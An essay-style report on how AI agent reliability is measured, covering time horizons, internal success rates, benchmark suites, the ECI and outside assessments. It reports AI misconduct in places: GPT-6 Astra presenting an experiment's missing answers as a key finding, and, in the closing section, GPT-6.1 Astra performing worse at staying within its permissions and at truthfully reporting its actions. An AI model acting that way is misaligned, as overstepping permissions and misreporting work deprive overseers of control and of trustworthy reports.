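Critics have questioned whether the ECI is the right starting point. Their objection is strongest for the 26.7-hour projection, which, with a slope of 0.6, implies a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, longer than any task METR has. The 6.6-hour projection is safer because it implies a 50% horizon of 66 hours, which is within the range of METR's newest tasks and not far from the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

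The 133-fold ratio also compares the best models from any company with what agents do inside OpenAI. If Anthropic's models are far ahead, as another of Naam's critics suggests, some of the ratio reflects a difference between companies. The 33-fold ratio avoids this problem by matching the projection to the models in use.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. Benchmark makers usually check that someone can solve each task, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If a share q of tasks is impossible, an agent's success rate can't exceed 1 − q. Dividing OpenAI's two rates by 1 − q gives the success rates on the possible tasks, and refitting the curve to those rates shows how much the horizons change.

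| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 times as long, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. The real share of impossible tasks is unknown and may differ by type of work. For monitoring training runs, the success rate is 79%, so the share can't be much above a fifth unless the classifier counts a lot of bad work as successful.

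Human times are uncertain on both sides of the comparison. OpenAI's are estimates, and so are most of METR's for long tasks. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's times could make its horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR also times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the project well. In that case, OpenAI's three-hour tasks would take a newcomer longer. If they took three times as long, the ratio of 33 would fall to 11.

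The internal horizons also fall in a range where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in METR's suite hardly get harder for models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, a small improvement in an agent could move its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to 13. A small decline could move it to 2 minutes and raise the ratio to about 200. A ratio based on a 12-minute horizon is therefore unreliable, even if every success rate is correct.

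Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and this affects Naam's argument in two ways. A benchmark's tasks stay the same, so a better model scores higher. In real use, researchers give a better model harder work, so its success rate may stay flat while it accomplishes more. This is a good reason to doubt that slow growth in the internal horizon means agents are improving slowly. It explains less well why the horizon is short to begin with, because researchers also hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail. If they handed over everything, success rates would probably be lower.

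These corrections multiply, so a few modest ones could remove most of the ratio. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible and the human times are off by a factor of three, the ratio falls from 33 to about 4. But under the same assumptions, which are guesses chosen to favour the benchmarks, the benchmark curve still predicts 62% success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, 16 points more than OpenAI's researchers observed. The ratio of 33 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of several, but removing the shortfall completely would take larger or additional errors.

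METR's results also suggest that part of the shortfall is real. Its original time-horizon study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR describes the tasks in its suite as much "cleaner" than paid work. A time horizon measured on clean tasks is therefore probably longer than it would be on messy ones.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI had people judge success, whereas OpenAI's data relies on a model to do so. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the work of six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They used rubrics based on the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

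In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The criteria that agents meet may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. For instance, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

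One mistake shows why a person had to do the grading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An expert could see that this conclusion was wrong, but a program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report contained results could have passed the work.

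The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that requires judgment. When Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, the model put too much information in the chart. An Epoch AI designer given the same task produced a clean, simple one.

Even a much higher average could leave an agent unfit for unattended work. If a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one independently, an agent that meets 65% of criteria will satisfy all ten about 1% of the time, and one that meets 80% will do so about 11% of the time. Someone would have to correct either agent's work on most tasks, although the better agent's work would need fewer corrections. In practice, criteria aren't independent, and a result that fails one is more likely to fail another.

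Every result fell short partly because of how Epoch AI maintains the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the test drops tasks once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents fail. The results therefore show what agents can't yet do at Epoch AI, but not what share of its work they could take over.

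### Why counts of output don't measure reliability

A company can also study real use by counting what people produce with AI. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

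Output can also grow faster than progress, because the work that agents can't speed up takes a growing share of the time. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it four times as fast. The project then takes 62.5% as long as before (0.5 + 0.5/4), so it moves only 1.6 times as fast. Unreliable agents could cause a similar gap if researchers generate a lot of code and throw much of it away.

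Somebody also has to check the extra output. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Anyone counting finished manuscripts on the day of release would have included all seventeen.

More output means more errors even if the error rate stays the same. If a software team has to undo 2% of its code changes, going from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 raises the number it undoes from 20 to 40. This count leaves out faults that the team fixes with another change or doesn't notice for months.

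Counts of finished work don't show how reliable agents are, because people check and repair the agents' work before it is counted. Suppose one developer's agent completes nine tasks out of ten and another's completes only five. If both developers repair or redo the failures, each submits ten good pieces of code, though the second spends more time on repairs. To learn about reliability from such data, a firm would have to record every task developers gave to an agent, including abandoned ones, and the time people spent checking and repairing the results.

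## How do developers use benchmarks when reliability limits what they can deploy?

Developers use benchmarks mainly to compare training methods, models, or successive versions of a product. A benchmark can work well for these comparisons even if its score poorly predicts how often the agent will succeed for a customer. To decide whether to release an agent, a developer also needs to know how often it fails and how much harm the failures do, and few benchmarks measure either.

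Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models, and product teams build agents with these models, for example to answer questions from a shop's customers. The table shows what each use of a test requires.

| Use | Who does it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering training | Laboratories | Tasks the model often fails, little noise and a low cost per run |
| Choosing a model | Mostly product teams | Tasks like the team's own, in the team's own harness |
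| Catching regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) | Both | Tasks the agent nearly always passes, with enough runs to show a small drop |
| Deciding on release | Both | A success rate on realistic work, and a record of harmful behaviour |

A benchmark suite that works for one purpose often doesn't work for another. A task that a model already passes 99% of the time is of little use for measuring improvements from training, because the score can rise by at most one percentage point. But the same task is useful for detecting regressions, since a few failures in a row almost certainly mean that something has broken.

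During training, the main problem with benchmarks is noise in the scores. Suppose a laboratory runs two versions of a model once on each of 500 tasks, and both succeed about 30% of the time. If the results are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a real improvement of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. To detect it reliably, the laboratory needs more tasks, more runs or a score finer than pass or fail.

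Public benchmarks rarely resemble the work that product teams do. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026) claims that most teams that ship agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), which draws on work with more than 50 companies, warns that evaluation tools lead teams to use generic metrics before they have looked at their own data.

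### Hard suites and easy suites

Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents recommends keeping two sets of tasks. A capability suite contains tasks the agent mostly fails, which leaves room for the score to rise. A regression suite contains tasks the agent should pass nearly every time, so any clear drop in the score is a warning. Once the agent does a hard task well, the team can move that task to the regression suite to check whether the agent can still do it reliably.

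Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, such as complaints in a support queue. Early changes to an agent usually have large effects, so a small suite can detect them. The suite should also include cases where the agent shouldn't take the action being tested. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, a model that always searched would have looked perfect.

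A low score on a hard suite can result from flaws in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task first if a leading model fails it in all 100 attempts.

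Developers may also not notice when a hard test suite stops being informative. The code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model a single try at short coding tasks and didn't capture the gains on longer ones. Qodo then built a new test for agents, which showed the progress much more clearly. Anthropic says teams that already have good tests can move to a new model within days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

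### A refund agent with a better average

Anthropic's guide includes an example test for an agent that handles refunds. A program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket. An LLM judge scores whether the agent was sympathetic and explained the outcome clearly.

Suppose a shop has 50 such tasks and is deciding whether to replace its model with a newer one. Thirty of the tasks are routine refunds, and 20 are hard cases, such as an order the customer paid for partly with a gift card. Suppose also that every task within a group has the same success rate, and that 95% of the shop's real requests are routine.

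| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks, single attempt | 99% | 93% |
| Hard tasks, single attempt | 40% | 70% |
| All 50 tasks, single attempt | 75% | 84% |
| All 50 tasks, five successes out of five (pass^5) | 57% | 48% |
| Failures in 10,000 real requests | 395 | 815 |

A team that looked only at the average would switch models, and its customers would see twice as many failures. The average rises because hard cases make up 40% of the suite, but they are only 5% of real requests. Pass^5 shows the loss of consistency. Splitting the suite in two would also show it, since the hard score rises from 40% to 70% while the easy score falls from 99% to 93%. If the shop can recognise hard cases in advance, it could send only those to the new model and cut failures to 245 per 10,000 requests.

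The team could still miss the fall from 99% to 93% if it ran each routine task only once. There is a 37% chance that the new model would fail at most one of the 30 tasks, which would look like a normal result for the old model. With five runs of each task, the team could investigate whenever more than three of the 150 runs failed. This rule would flag the new model more than 99% of the time and raise a false alarm about the old one 6% of the time.

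### Reading transcripts and monitoring real use

Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some transcripts. On one flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the grader recorded a failure. An airline might not want an agent that finds loopholes in its rules, even when they help the customer, and the team can only decide whether the behavior is acceptable if someone reads the transcript.

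Tests before launch cover only the situations the team thought of. After launch, the team can monitor real conversations, which often reveal new kinds of failure, but only after customers have been affected. Real conversations also have no answer key. Complaints give some indication of failures, but few users complain, and those who do tend to report severe problems.

A company can also give two versions of an agent to different customers and compare the results, a method called A/B testing. This measures what happens to real users, but it is slow when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, the company needs about 7,700 conversations with each version, and somebody has to work out which ones failed. Large services can do this in a day, but a small company might need months. Running a regression suite before launch is much faster,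 and the team can expand the suite with each new failure it finds in use.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Individual benchmarks saturate, so laboratories and forecasters also track combined indexes such as the ECI, which uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, much as item-response theory does for test-takers and questions. The expected score is

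score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together.

This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of about 140, and a model that scores 73% on the harder one has a capability of about 160. The difference in difficulty is estimated from other models that were tested on both. An index also needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks, because scores barely rise once a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty. If a model improves from 180 to 190, its score rises by only 0.4 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 3 points on the harder one.

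One number can summarise many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may work on every subject before each release, or models may have a general ability that affects all their scores, comparable to IQ in people. In the second case, a higher ECI would be better evidence that a model will also do well on work that no benchmark covers.

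Under either explanation, the ECI can rise without agents becoming more dependable. The index uses average scores, so the steady and erratic agents from earlier, which both succeed 80% of the time, would get the same capability estimate. It also combines subjects, so a gain in mathematics can outweigh a loss in customer service. The formula does give weight to removing a model's last failures, since going from 95% to 99% counts as a larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 75%. But scores in that range are the most sensitive to faulty tasks, and a model could reach 99% on a benchmark and still often fail to handle a shop's refunds correctly.

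The distance between two ECI scores is also hard to interpret. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark data may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. Measuring how fast AI is progressing requires a scale on which each point means the same amount of ability, but the ECI's scale depends on the formula its makers chose. Epoch AI itself calls the method "just an early attempt". A product team can't assume that ten more points will halve its agent's failures.

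### Measures of progress that disagree

Laboratories also measure a model before it learns to act as an agent. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

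Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). But neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in its trend at that time.

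In a preliminary note on 5 December, METR's researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. A model can therefore score higher on benchmarks than another model with almost the same loss. Both indexes capture both kinds of progress because they let models use as many tokens as is useful. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's models have relied on the two kinds in different proportions over time.

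Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a related reason in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and teaches it skills such as writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

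| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, have higher scores. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

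Loss is still useful for steering pretraining, because it predicts how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. Kaplan objects to using it as a limit because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can shift it by changing how they train or format the test. A limit on loss might also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These suit his aim of controlling the pace of development, but none measures how often an agent completes its work correctly.

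### Whether a ranking is enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally flawed and has studied why they helped the field advance anyway. His answer is largely that a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to new conditions better than the scores do.

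The standard example is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the deep learning boom of 2012. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Developers could usually have picked the best design from the old scores, but they would have overestimated its accuracy on the new ones.

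Rankings of language models are less trustworthy, because some developers train more than others on material that resembles the tests. Hardt and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same additional training on such material before comparing them. Outsiders usually can't do this with closed models.

A benchmark can rank agents correctly without showing how often they will succeed in a company's own work. For example, three agents that keep their benchmark order might succeed at that work 99.5%, 99% and 98% of the time, or 91%, 88% and 80%. A company that needs 98% could use any of them in the first case and none in the second. The order also depends on the measure. On Bank-World, Grok 4.7 ranked first by pass@8, which counts a task as passed if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, but last by pass^8, which requires all eight to succeed. A company that chooses by average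 score could also pick the less dependable agent.

Hardt's argument is strongest for training and for choosing between models, where a developer mainly needs to know which option is better. It is less useful for deciding whether to release an agent, because the best one available may still not be good enough.

The same distinction applies to Epoch AI's nine questions. Several are about comparisons or trends, such as how far open models lag behind closed ones in different fields and whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI considers the ECI very useful for judging whether progress has sped up, but has also cautioned that an acceleration on its benchmarks may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Other questions are about what AI can do at all, such as whether it can produce new ideas or improve at a task through repeated attempts. Reliability matters less for these questions because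 a single success can be informative.

Reliability matters most for Epoch AI's questions about jobs and economic impact, which it answers more tentatively than its others. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham guesses that fast, reliable computer use will lead many more people to adopt AI, but says nobody can tell exactly how reliable it must be. He expects tests of whole jobs to look more like repeated case studies than traditional benchmarks. His favourite case study is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A single café can reveal kinds of failure that a benchmark would miss, but it is far too small a sample to estimate a success rate.

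In a discussion among Epoch AI staff about whether benchmarks are doomed, one participant thought benchmarks explain less of what people want to know than they used to. Another called this almost a golden age for benchmarks, because there is more to measure as models become more capable. Both can be right, since benchmarks may provide more information each year while covering a smaller share of what developers want to know.

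### What assessors use when the tests run out

Outside assessors already rely heavily on other evidence. In June, METR found that even its hardest software tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos 5. In September, METR ran only a few tests of its own on Claude Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

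Staff surveys are quick to run and can cover work that no benchmark includes, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

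Even if none of 20 randomly chosen employees believes that a model could replace a researcher, as many as 14% of all employees might believe it. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't make people better at judging how much AI helps them, which METR's earlier research found to be difficult.

Usage records show what agents actually did. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how they allocate their computing power. Because the public can't check these figures, Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

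METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR had unusually deep access for the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also used staff surveys.

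METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Since October 2025, scores on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models, and not its internal ones, could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting acceleration.

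METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's ECI growth roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the faster growth is real but is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR accepts that other factors probably played a part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

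Deep access gave METR better evidence than any public benchmark, but outsiders can't use it to settle this dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping competitors. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

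Access also doesn't remove the need for judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of the August report, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is hard to apply when nobody can measure precisely whether a model has crossed it.

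A company can't determine from METR's assessment whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy. The assessment relies on benchmarks that are increasingly saturated and cover well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how well they reflect real-world ability. Usage records come closer to answering the question if they include failures and corrections, as OpenAI's internal success rates do.

### A release that conduct decided

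A capable agent can still be unfit for release because of how it behaves. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model promised to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at completing tasks without human help.

OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *"More Deceptive Than Predecessor"* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

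Both kinds of misconduct matter more when an agent works alone. A user who watches every step can stop an agent that opens the wrong application, but a user who returns after eight hours depends on the agent's report. If an agent completes more tasks but misreports some of them, the remaining failures are harder to find. An ordinary benchmark would miss the misreporting because its grader checks the final result and usually ignores the agent's claims about it.

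OpenAI could make this decision without knowing exactly how often GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep its permissions in real use. It only needed to know that the model did worse than the one customers already had, much as a failed regression test is enough to hold back a software update. But a better result than its predecessor's wouldn't have shown that the model was safe, because the predecessor may also overstep too often.

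A developer needs far more runs to show that misconduct is rare enough. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 1,000. There is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that a suite of 500 tasks would reveal no violations, but an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would commit about ten violations daily. The developer can reduce the damage by requiring approval for some actions, such as issuing refunds above $100, and can then relax those limits as evidence from real use accumulates.
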